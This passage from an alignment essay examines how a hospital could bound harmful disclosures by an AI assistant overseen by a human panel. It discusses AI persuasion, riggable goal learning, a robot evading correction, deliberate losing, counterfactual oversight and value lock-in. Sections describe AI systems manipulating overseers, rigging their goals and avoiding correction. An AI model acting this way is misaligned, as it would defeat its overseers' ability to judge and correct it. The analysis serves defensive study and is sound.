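The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and across the groups the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader made inaccurate claims. Among people the researchers surveyed again, most of them about ten months later, the effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers the hospital little protection, because its panel votes soon after reading the note.

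The participants were paid volunteers, each judging public policy alone, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade them. Twelve people with a duty to patients and access to the files might be harder to persuade. The study shows that current systems can shift considered opinions, but it doesn't measure how much they could shift verdicts about harm.

Suppose a note lowers each member's chance of recognising a harmful disclosure from 70 to 60 per cent. If the members vote independently and seven votes are needed, the panel's miss rate $m$ rises from 11.8 to 33.5 per cent. With $d = 0.001$, the limit $d/(1-m)$ rises only from 0.0011 to 0.0015. Persuasion that works equally on every case therefore does modest damage. An assistant that concentrates its persuasion on the disclosures it is most likely to make is much more dangerous, because $m$ is the share of that assistant's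 harmful disclosures that the panel misses.

### Learning a goal and rigging it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse systems that learn their goal from people while already pursuing it. Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as his goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, so the child does better if the answer is "banker". Whether he can manipulate the answer depends on what the parents would say:

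| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either answer equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

A learning process is unriggable if the learner's actions cannot change the goal it should expect to end up with, on average. Let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations, and $e(h)$ the average of the possible goals after that history, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onward, this sum is the same for every policy $\pi$:

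$$\sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

In the last row of the table, the sum depends on which parent the child asks, so he is choosing his goal and only appears to be learning it.

Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition. Some fact about the world, $\mu$, must fix the probabilities of the possible goals $R$, and the history may only supply evidence about that fact:

$$\Pr(R \mid h)\ =\ \sum_\mu \Pr(R \mid \mu)\,\Pr(\mu \mid h)$$

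The first row of the table meets this condition, because the parents agree and asking either one reveals what both think. The second row does not, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the world determines the child's goal until he chooses which parent to ask.

Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average goals, and the two lead to the same behaviour. But the counterpart's goals may be strange mixtures, such as one and a half times the banker's goal minus half the doctor's, so the equivalence does not make the original process safe.

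Their chess example shows how an unriggable process can still go wrong. A coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the goal, so that the goal becomes a win for its opponent. Whether or not it does this, the goal is a win for white half the time, so the process is unriggable. The system reverses the goal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

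A hospital could fail to detect the same trick. Suppose half of all disputed files are harmful to release, and the assistant's notes reverse every verdict. The panel still judges half the files harmful, so an auditor who checks only the approval rate sees nothing unusual.

Riggable learning can make a system act against every goal it might have. If the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career he ends up with, he still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is better than the 1 he gets by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal system never makes this kind of sacrifice when its learning process is unriggable. Every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its goals.

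In a small simulation, they also found a system that chose not to ask. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until it asked, the system treated each career as equally likely to be its goal. It pursued the banker's money and scored 4.9 points by its own estimate, but its score on the correct goal was −0.1. The hospital's gate prevents this by refusing any draft the panel has not judged. An assistant that could act on its own best guess until the panel answered would have a reason not to ask awkward questions.

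If the panel only reports harm, the hospital can try to make the learning uninfluenceable by having the assistant learn about harm itself and treat the votes as evidence. The assistant would then gain nothing by persuading the panel, because it would know that it had caused the vote. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this direct learning and points out its weakness, which is that the designers must specify how people's answers depend on the truth, even when the system has misled those people. They cannot learn this from data, because the data never contain the truth. The June 2026 design for a "disinterested" Predictor tries to remove any motive to persuade.

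If the panel's judgment defines harm, there is no separate fact about harm to learn. The hospital then has to specify which of the panel's possible verdicts counts, or keep the assistant from influencing the verdict.

### The verdict the panel would have given

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate one solution with an envelope. A system told to pursue whatever goal somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its instructions refer to the goal that somebody *would have written* if nobody had switched the system on. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

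For the hospital, a disclosure would be harmful if the panel would have condemned it after reading only a clerk's standard form. The verifier then needs a world model that can predict how twelve people would have voted in circumstances that did not occur. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a system could learn this provided that the causes of people's judgments are learnable and work the same way with and without the system's influence.

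The hypothetical panel also lacks any information the assistant could legitimately have given it. Suppose the assistant finds the court order against the night caller, which the clerk's form does not mention. Every member of the real panel would condemn naming the ward if told about the order. The hypothetical panel is never told, so it approves the disclosure, and the assistant is allowed to name the ward.

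The hospital can reduce this loss by requiring the clerk to check for court orders, but then whoever designs the form decides which verdict is correct. In Armstrong and colleagues' simulation, the default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer became the right one by definition. They also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This defence therefore conflicts with letting the hospital's panel revise the meaning of harm as it goes along.

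The hospital could get some evidence about the missing verdict from a second panel. It could pick cases at random and send only the clerk's form for each to twelve people who have never read the assistant's notes. A single disagreement would prove little, since two panels often disagree by chance. A consistent difference over many cases would show that the notes change verdicts, but not whether they inform the members or mislead them. The hospital should compare the panels case by case as well as on average, because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

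### Sealing the panel off

The hospital could instead ban the notes, so that the panel sees only the request, the draft and the clerk's form. Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence on how much such restrictions help. Their AI systems normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly. When the researchers held them to roughly the length and speed of the debaters, about 50 words every minute and a half, the systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters. But they kept most of their influence and, at nearly 10 points, were still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

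A complete seal is also impossible, because the panel must read a draft that the assistant writes. The draft can include a sentence meant to reassure the panel. The assistant may also affect which cases reach the panel and in what order, and members may hear about its earlier disclosures from colleagues or newspapers. To prove that the seal holds, the verifier needs a model of all these routes.

The drawback is that members can no longer question the assistant, which may be the only one that has read the whole file. A clerk could answer their questions instead, though this would take up the clerk's time. For standard replies, the hospital could go further and have the panel vote on the wording before the assistant starts work, which leaves the assistant very little opportunity to persuade the panel.

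### Fixing the date of judgment

The hospital could also judge every disclosure by the panel's views on the day the assistant started, which nothing the assistant does later can change. But the verifier then has to know what the members would have said that day about cases they never saw, which again means using a surrogate or assuming axioms.

Carroll and colleagues describe what the hospital loses by using a fixed standard. A therapy chatbot that learns a patient's values at the start may keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would later have questioned. A fixed standard also doesn't stop the system from influencing people. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and then to remain one.

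A system with a fixed standard may also resist correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that should collect diamonds but starts with a faulty program that rewards rocks. A user will correct the program if the robot passes by. If the robot foresees the correction and judges its future by the faulty program, it avoids the user and collects rocks. A robot that plans as though no correction will come has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds. The hospital needs to be able to add an urgent refusal during the period, so it would want an assistant of the second kind.

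Renewing the date at each verification limits how outdated the standard can become, but it also lets the assistant influence the next standard by persuading panel members during the current period. Those members may sincerely endorse the views it gave them. The hospital could avoid this by getting the new verdicts from people who had no contact with the assistant.

### Forbidding influence in a separate clause

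The last defence keeps the definition of harm but also requires that the system not influence the panel. In the strict form that Carroll and colleagues consider, each of the panel's possible states of mind must be as likely as if the system had done nothing. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy that meets this requirement is to do nothing. They also propose allowing influence when the person would prefer the result to inaction in every state of mind he might reach. Bob wants opposite things in his two states of mind, so this rule also permits only inaction in his case.

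The hospital can tolerate some influence if it knows how much. Consider a single request, and let $\tau$ be the probability that the assistant makes a disclosure which the panel passes only because of the assistant's influence. Let $V_0$ be the event that the assistant makes a disclosure the uninfluenced panel would have condemned. Either the real panel condemns it too, which has probability at most $d$, or the influence got it through. So:

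$$\Pr(V_0)\ \le\ d+\tau, \qquad \Pr(\text{real harm})\ \le\ \frac{d+\tau}{1-m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ is the miss rate of the uninfluenced panel on the harms the assistant causes. With $d = 0.001$ and $m_0 = 0.2$, influence that gets one bad disclosure through in every hundred requests raises the limit on real harm elevenfold, from 0.00125 to $0.011/0.8 = 0.01375$. The clause is useful only if it keeps $\tau$ at or below $d$. The hospital could hardly confirm that by comparing two panels, because the panels would disagree by chance far more often than once in a thousand contested cases.

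This version of the clause restricts only influence that moves the verdict toward "harmless". The assistant may tell the panel about the court order, because that moves the verdict toward "harmful" and does not add to $\tau$. It may not tell the panel that the patient gave the caller written permission, even if he did. The clerk would have to confirm the permission and put it on the form. This restriction makes the assistant less helpful to honest callers, but that seems acceptable for a guarantee meant to limit harm.

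### When the code works and the vote is disputed

Polymarket, a site where users bet on yes-or-no questions about events, already uses software that acts on human verdicts, which people have strong reasons to influence. It refers disputes to an outside service called UMA. Anyone can propose an outcome by staking a $750 bond, and anyone can challenge it (CoinDesk, 2025). If a dispute follows, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, with more tokens giving more votes, and the result determines the payout.

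In March 2025, Polymarket users had bet $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. The market resolved to "yes" although the two sides had announced no agreement, and many users suspected that a large token holder had manipulated the vote. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but let it stand. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) reports that a single actor had used 25 per cent of the voting power. If everyone votes, a voter with that share needs just over a third of the remaining votes to win.

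The complaints are about the vote, not the software that pays out based on its result. A proof that the software always pays the side that wins the vote would have been correct throughout, as is the theorem about the hospital's gate.

Other disputes were about what the question meant. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* describes one in which more than $160 million depended on the definition of "suit". *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) describes another, over whether an interim deal met a requirement of "permanent" peace. A third market was on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold some by that date but disclosed the sale on 1 June, so voters had to decide whether the date of the sale or the date of its confirmation counted. A voter could honestly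 take either side of such a question, which also makes it easier for a voter with money at stake to vote for his own bet.

Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of votes on these disputes. At least 60 per cent of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in nearly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest holdings accounted for over half the votes. UMA also fines people who vote with the minority, which it says pushes voters toward the correct outcome. But if voters expect a large holder to win, the fine gives them a reason to vote the same way, whatever they believe.

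A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal that it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket said only 0.2 per cent of its contracts lead to a vote. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements without describing them. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

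None of this involved an AI system persuading anyone. A hospital can avoid the worst of it by giving each member one vote and excluding anyone with a stake in the case. But the assistant would still be an interested party in the process if its developers trained it to get its drafts approved.

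## Can an imagined ideal deliberation replace a real panel?

Harm could be defined as whatever the panel *would* conclude with all the facts and as much time as it wanted, the verdict written $H^*$ earlier. Because the twelve panelists never actually meet, nobody can bribe them, flatter them or tire them out, and the assistant can't sway them with its covering notes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy "indirect normativity". The difficulty for a safety proof is that nobody can consult an imagined panel.

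### A goal defined by a computation that nobody runs

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned the strategy into mathematics. He did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that an AI system could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences. Two other sources explain the construction: *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, and *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a LessWrong discussion in which Christiano answered objections. It has four steps:

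1. Record images of one person's brain, and define a mathematical model of her as the result of a brute-force search for a program that explains the data.
2. Describe an imaginary environment for the modelled person, with unlimited computing power.
3. Define what she would do there during centuries of reflection on what is good.
4. Make the output of that reflection the AI system's goal.

Nobody carries out the search or the reflection. The steps only have to be exact enough to determine a single output.

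Christiano expected the modelled person to begin by building herself a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, perhaps from copies of herself. The essay describes her final output as a utility function, which gives every possible world a score. In the discussion, Christiano said the output would probably be just a number, which the AI system tries to control. The system can affect the number because the imagined people can simulate it and choose the number based on how it behaves. Similarly, an examiner who knew exactly how a candidate thinks could mark an exam before the candidate sat it.

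The hospital needs only a yes or a no for each disclosure. Let $B$ be brain data from the twelve panel members. Let $E$ describe an imaginary meeting room, including its computers, the records the members can consult and a deadline. Then:

$$H^*(s,a)\ =\ \text{Reflect}(B,\,E,\,s,\,a)$$

"Reflect" is the program that runs the deliberation and returns 1 if at least seven members end up calling response $a$ harmful in situation $s$. The deadline addresses an objection from one participant in the discussion that people with total control of their surroundings would be tempted to put the question off forever. Without a deadline, $H^*$ might be undefined.

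This definition removes two problems that real panels have. $H^*$ always gives the same output for the same inputs, which makes it a functional oracle. The hospital also fixes $B$ and $E$ before the assistant starts work, so the assistant cannot later change the imagined members' starting views.

The protection is incomplete, because the imagined members still read a draft that the assistant wrote. In Christiano's version, the AI system can also influence the imagined people without sending them anything, because its choices affect their conclusions if they work out how it will behave. A participant replied that the program should take no input from the system and should not simulate it, but the imagined people might decide that such a simulation was useful and run one anyway. *An argument against indirect normativity* mentions another objection, which Christiano reportedly accepted as serious,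 but does not state it, although the replies to the post discuss whether outsiders could blackmail such a system.

### What each proposal fixes in advance

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already proposed, more ambitiously, that an AI system should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". That last condition distinguishes his proposal from one that imagines each person deciding alone. He introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. The method can also rewrite itself if people's improved wishes call for that. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as he published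 it.

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) starts from a real event in which somebody receives a question, works on it for a while and sends back an answer. The AI system's goal then depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different. The hospital could hold one such session on 1 March, with the twelve panel members in a room and a clerk to check the records. A disclosure would count as harmful if the panel, given a file describing it in that session, would have said so.

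The formal definition has to locate the question inside a complete description of the world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a "carver" function, which splits a world into the question and everything else and supplies a way to put another question in. Most splits return garbage when applied to other worlds, and the hope is that the ones that work will outweigh the noise. At the hospital, even a split that finds the file could replace the copy on the server while the members are reading a printout, and they would then answer the old question. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson wrote the proposal out in full and believed they had filled in most of the critical details.

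An afternoon is short, but the answer can be a request for another session with a new question, so a chain of sessions can add up to a long reflection. *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a recursive version, in which a person can consult a machine that perfectly imitates her, and the imitated person can consult such a machine too. The post calls this the best precisely specified model of a person's enlightened judgment, but also "pretty problematic".

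| Proposal | Whose judgment | Under what conditions | What the AI system must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | One person, modelled from brain data | Unlimited computing power and a very long time | The output of the reflection |
| Yudkowsky | Humankind | More knowledge, faster thought, better character, shared growth | The wishes on which people would agree, and any changes to the method |
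| Leake | Whoever answered one real question | The real time and place, with another question | The answer that would have come back |

Yudkowsky's conditions come closest to what people mean by wise judgment, but he stated them in everyday language and thought nobody could write an ordinary program for them. A verifier needs a formula, which the other two proposals aim to supply.

A formula requires many choices that look technical but aren't. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of whether to model hunger. Hungry people reason worse and are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but knowing hunger is also part of how people come to sympathise with others who suffer. The designers must also choose how long the reflection lasts, with little intuition about the right answer. QACI avoids some of these choices because the people in the session have real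 bodies and eat, but it requires others. A session on 1 March can use only what was knowable that day, so if a court issues an order on 2 March for a former partner to stay away, the panel's answer will ignore the order unless the question mentions it.

### An exact definition with an unknown value

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's goal to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is exactly defined but too large for anyone to count. Mathematicians can still prove that primes make up less than half of the total, because even numbers above 2 are never prime, and deeper theorems show that the share is far less than one per cent. Those proofs rest on centuries of knowledge about primes, and nobody has comparable theorems about twelve people reflecting for a hundred years.

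A gate that asks a real panel for permission satisfies the hospital's rule whoever the members are. An imagined ideal panel cannot give permission, so a design must work without it. If the verifier assumes nothing about $H^*$, the only design that passes is one that never discloses anything.

The verifier can prove more if it assumes axioms, such as that the ideal panel would let a test result go to the doctor who ordered the test. But the ideal panel never votes, so the hospital can't refute a false axiom about it with a single vote, as it could for its real panel. The closest it can come to a test is to argue about what reflective people would think, and a false axiom could go unnoticed for years despite such arguments.

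Christiano thought an AI system could have well-founded beliefs about the output without computing it. People can already do this. Almost anyone would bet that the twelve, on reflection, would condemn telling a stalker which ward his victim is on. An AI system as capable as people could reach the same conclusion, perhaps by watching them or asking them questions.

A participant in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* replied with a thought experiment in which a cryptographic hash replaces the brain data in the definition. The hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and the new definition begins with an instruction to recover the data by brute force. If no other data share the fingerprint, the new definition has exactly the same value as the old one. We would still expect the output to condemn torture, but only because we know the fingerprint came from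 a human brain. Somebody with only the formula could not work that out. A verifier trying to prove such a claim therefore needs empirical premises about where the definition came from and how people think.

The formula does allow more modest proofs. The verifier can prove that $H^*$ gives at most one verdict on each case, and that the verdict does not depend on the assistant's covering notes. It can also prove conditional claims whose axioms are stated explicitly.

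The real panel supplies evidence about the ideal one. Let $m^*$ be the share of the disclosures that the ideal panel would condemn, among those the assistant makes, for which the real panel raises no objection. If the verifier has limited the chance of a disclosure that the real panel would condemn to $d$, the earlier derivation gives:

$$\Pr(\text{the ideal panel would condemn the disclosure})\ \le\ \frac{d}{1-m^*}$$

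The hospital can't measure $m^*$, but it can measure how verdicts move as conditions improve. Suppose 10 per cent of the panel's verdicts change when members get the whole file and an hour to read it, and a further 3 per cent change when they get a week. If each later stage changed 30 per cent as many verdicts as the one before it, all the remaining stages together would change:

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.3}{1-0.3}\ \approx\ 0.013$$

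If the pattern held, only about 1.3 per cent of verdicts would still change. That is encouraging, but the pattern is an assumption, and it could fail because an argument that persuades people only after ten years of thought would not change any verdicts in the first week.

An AI system that pursues $H^*$ or Christiano's number as a goal without knowing its value poses a further problem. One participant in the discussion worried that the system might consume the universe's resources to compute the value. Others feared what it might do to the present world before it learned what its goal was. These worries apply less to the hospital, where $H^*$ is used only to limit what the assistant may do. An assistant in doubt can refuse, and more computing power would only let it refuse less often.

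### How the order of discussion changes the verdict

So far $H^*$ has had a single value because $E$ fixes every detail of the deliberation. But small changes to $E$ may change that value, and then it is unclear why anyone should care about the one the hospital happened to define.

The three-member panel that judged the old psychiatric file shows how this can happen. Its members thought, by two to one on each question, that the disclosure set back the patient's interests, that he had not consented, and that the disclosure was not harmful. Suppose the panel settles questions in order and stays consistent with its earlier answers. Its verdict then depends on the order, even though the members, their opinions and the facts stay the same. If it begins with interests and consent, it must conclude that the disclosure was harmful. If it begins with harm and then turns to interests, it finds that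 the disclosure was harmless but set back the patient's interests, so it must conclude that he consented.

With unlimited time, the three might talk until they agreed, and the order would no longer matter. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* calls it plausible that a long reflection would settle into a stable moral view. But a longer deliberation also gives chance more opportunities to change the outcome. One participant in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* objected that early choices about the imaginary environment would shape all the later ones, so the process might be chaotic. Yudkowsky likewise expected different possible futures of Fred to write different AI systems.

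For a rough sense of scale, suppose that on any day of reflection there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that some trivial event sends the panel down a lastingly different path. Over a single day this hardly matters. Over a hundred years, the chance that it happens at least once is:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{36{,}500}\ \approx\ 0.97$$

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented, but any fixed daily chance leads to the same result if the reflection lasts long enough. Some changes of path would leave the verdict on the night call the same. A change might well alter the verdict on the historian who wants old files, because that case depends more on people's views of privacy and scholarship than on any fact.

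Some paths are also worse than others. *Normative extrapolated volition* distinguishes valid arguments from arguments that merely change people's minds, and describes an imaginary pattern of rotating spirals that effectively hacks a human brain. Because the imagined panel reads the assistant's drafts, a definition of ideal deliberation has to exclude such things. Cailloux and Meinard (2019) provide part of what this requires in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, which formally defines a person's deliberated judgment by their stance toward arguments and counter-arguments. The hospital could likewise count a verdict as settled only if no available counter-argument would overturn it, but somebody would still have to decide which arguments are available. If they include the spirals, the verdict means nothing. If they include only good arguments, the hospital needs a standard for good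 arguments about harm, which is close to the circularity that arose when the panel's members had to be wise.

### Advisers who may no longer resemble us

Long reflection can also change the people who do it. One critic of Christiano's proposal asked what would happen if you were kidnapped and made to spend your life in a box considering an obvious moral question. You might go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite, and a simulation of you would do the same. Removing boredom and resentment from the simulation would alter the person whose judgment the definition was supposed to use.

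Christiano replied that an unlimited computer makes the box very comfortable, but he added that the modelled person would soon notice she was in a hypothetical situation, because nobody has infinitely powerful computers. He suspected that this discovery would change his own views about whether people in hypothetical situations matter morally. Other participants doubted that anyone could resist the pleasures available, or hold a community together for so long without its values drifting. They suggested testing such a process against basic sanity checks, which might catch gross failures but could not cover centuries.

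The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a deeper objection in the mid-1990s, against theories that define a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed. Full information about a life seems to include knowing what it is like to live it. An ideal panel member would then need to know what it is like to hide from a violent former partner, and what it is like never to have had anything to hide. But someone who remembers the first life cannot experience the second as the person living it does. Forgetting each life before starting the next would not help, because she has to remember them all to compare them. Even if a person could hold thousands of lives in mind at once, a patient might reasonably ask why the preferences of such a strange being should decide what harms him.

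This objection is strong if the ideal panel has complete information, but much weaker if it knows only a little more than the real one. In the night call example, the only additional fact the ideal panel knows is the court order, and a panellist who learns about it is still recognisably the same person.

Yudkowsky measures this difference as "distance". At short distance, your present self would readily agree with the extrapolated verdict once somebody explained it. At medium distance, you would agree only after extended education and argument, and at long distance you would find the verdict incomprehensible. He also warns people against extrapolating a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at it and too fond of meddling. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter between humans. The same warning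 applies to a hospital manager who overrules the real panel because he believes an ideal one would decide differently.

### Acting only where the paths agree

If different paths of reflection lead to different verdicts, the hospital can still act on the verdicts they share. Yudkowsky's proposal uses people's wishes only where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and otherwise leaves options open. He treats agreement as a matter of degree, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60 per cent. He also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, we would have good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have but little reason to fill our lives with more.

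For the hospital, let $H^*_1, \dots, H^*_k$ be the verdicts reached on $k$ paths, which might differ in the order of discussion or in who speaks first. The cautious rule is:

$$\text{disclose } x \text{ only if } H^*_j(x)=0 \text{ on every path } j$$

Requiring every path to clear a disclosure can block harmless ones. Suppose each path clears a harmless disclosure with probability 0.95, independently. Ten paths all clear it with probability 0.60, and a hundred paths with probability 0.006, so with enough paths the rule blocks almost every such disclosure. If nine clear paths out of ten are enough, the same disclosure goes ahead with probability 0.91. The relaxed rule seems to reduce safety only slightly. If each path wrongly clears a harmful disclosure with probability 0.2, again independently, all ten do so about once in ten million cases, and at least nine do so about four times in a million.

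However, those tiny figures assume that the paths are independent. The paths share the same members and starting beliefs, so they can all miss the same harm. Agreement among the paths protects the verdict much better against chance effects of order than against what the members didn't know at the start.

Refusing whenever the paths disagree also works better for some requests than others. An emergency doctor who asks about allergies needs an answer, but some paths might lead to condemning the disclosure and others to condemning the refusal. Yudkowsky wanted an AI system in this position to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess. The attempt would then fail "visibly and safely". In the hospital, the equivalent would be to pass the request to a human doctor at once, which is sensible but works only when a doctor is available.

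The rule makes the definition less arbitrary but no easier to check, because nobody can compute any of the $k$ verdicts. Short-distance extrapolation is easier to check. If the hospital thinks the panel would change its verdict after learning about a court order, it can tell the members about the order and ask them. A rule that appeals to ideal judgment only where the real members would accept the correction is testable, but it needs the real members again. That seems worthwhile, since most of the hospital's likely errors involve missing facts.

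### Letting language models deliberate

Language models make it possible to simulate a deliberation instead of only imagining it. The hospital could give each of twelve copies of a model a different panel member's past ratings and stated reasons, have the copies discuss a case in writing, and count their votes. If the hospital fixes the model, the instructions and the random numbers, anyone with the same software can recompute the verdict. The simulated panel is a surrogate with a discussion added, so a proof about it doesn't cover the real panel.

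The hospital can run such a simulation 1,000 times with the speakers in different orders. It cannot do this with a real panel, because the members would remember the earlier discussion. If 400 runs end in "harmful" and 600 in "harmless", the order matters a good deal, at least in the simulation, and the case should go to real people. If all 1,000 runs agree, the case may be easy, or the simulated members may agree only because they are copies of one model.

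Models' limited accuracy in predicting individual people's judgments is a reason for caution about replacing a real panel. In *PluriHarms*, GPT-5's predictions of an individual's ratings were off by about 20 points out of 100. If the errors for twelve panel members were independent, averaging would divide the error by $\sqrt{12}$, leaving only about 6 points, but the error would stay near 20 if the model misjudged all twelve in the same direction. The people in that study also had not talked to one another, so a simulated deliberation would have the added task of predicting how discussion would change people's ratings.

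A fair test would compare the simulation's agreement with a real panel to the agreement between two real panels, rather than to perfect agreement. Two ethics committees picked at random from the twelve that reviewed the neonatal trial would agree only 59 per cent of the time. In a case this contested, a simulation that matched a real committee 59 per cent of the time would predict its decision as well as a second committee would.

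Such tests need many cases. Suppose two real panels agree on 85 per cent of the hospital's cases, and the simulation agrees with a real panel on 80 per cent. A study would need about 900 cases in each comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The hospital could manage this at three minutes a case. But a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to study a public question, may spend several weekends on one topic. If a simulation matched ten independent assemblies out of ten, we could be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate of agreement was above 74 per cent, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 0.05.

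The hospital can search simulated deliberations for objections that the real panel has overlooked, without trusting the simulated verdicts. Suppose each run has a one-in-fifty chance of producing the objection that the village and the rare diagnosis together identify the patient. If the runs are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 150 will produce it, and a clerk can check it in minutes. The hospital can pass on only the points that count against disclosure, to keep the simulation from persuading the panel to approve it.

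## Does deferring to a panel move lock-in to the choice of panel?

Somebody decided who could serve on the hospital's twelve-member panel, what question the members would answer, and how many votes it would take to block a disclosure. The hospital used a panel partly to avoid fixing the meaning of harm in advance, but these decisions may have fixed much of that meaning anyway.

### When is a value locked in?

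In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to molten glass. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes his warning that the glass may set and become "much harder to change". MacAskill sees a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" in history and calls the rigid state lock-in. *On What we Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes his argument that if lock-in will happen anyway, people should push for open-minded, morally exploratory values, but that removing the risk altogether would be better.

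Other writers define lock-in slightly differently. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value lock-in* describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future can no longer be altered. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson takes MacAskill to mean a time when the values that control actions stop changing. *What is lock-in* quotes a definition under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. A rule can meet some of these definitions and not others. If patients stay happy with a hospital rule for fifty years, the rule has stopped changing, but anyone with the authority could still alter it.

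Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI would make lock-in technically feasible for extremely long periods, perhaps millions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and change their minds. A computer can keep an exact record of somebody's values, correct any copying errors and continue to apply that record. The hospital's surrogate, the model trained to predict the panel's votes, is a small example. If nobody retrains it, its output for a given request will be the same in thirty years as it would be today.

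Nothing the hospital does will settle the long-term future, so lock-in here means that a value or rule has become impossible or very hard to change.

### What the hospital has already fixed

In the hospital's guarantee, the harm predicate is $H_P$, and the letter $P$ hides at least seven choices. Here is one way the hospital might have made them:

| Choice | What the hospital chose | What depends on it |
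|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Its adult patients | A patient's cousins have no vote on a genetic result that reveals their own risk |
| Who selects the members | The hospital's directors | Directors who want research income could prefer members who trust researchers |
| The question | "Would this disclosure harm the patient?" | Distress to relatives doesn't count |
| The information | A clerk's standard form | A court order counts only if the form mentions it |
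| The voting rule | Seven of twelve to call it harmful | A six-to-six split allows the disclosure |
| The default | Refuse until the panel votes | An emergency doctor waits for the allergies |
| The rule for changes | Nine of twelve members can change any of these choices | A panel split eight to four changes nothing |

These choices can decide whether a particular disclosure counts as harmful, even though none of them is about that disclosure. Suppose 40 per cent of patients and 60 per cent of the hospital's staff would call it harmful to give a historian an old psychiatric file. A panel of twelve patients drawn at random would call the disclosure harmful 16 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a panel of twelve staff. Real differences between groups are often smaller than this, as the ratings of AI output showed, but even a small difference in the pool can change the odds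 on a contested case.

The wording of the question matters in the same way. All twelve members might agree that the file would upset the patient's daughter and do nothing to the patient, who died years ago. If the question is about harm to the patient, they should vote "harmless". If the words "to the patient" were removed, they might all vote "harmful" without having changed their minds.

### Twelve people or twelve seats

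The hospital can define the panel as twelve named people, or as whoever holds twelve seats that it fills each year by lot. In the first year, both definitions can pick out the same people. If opinion later changes, the newly drawn members can judge harm differently from the original twelve.

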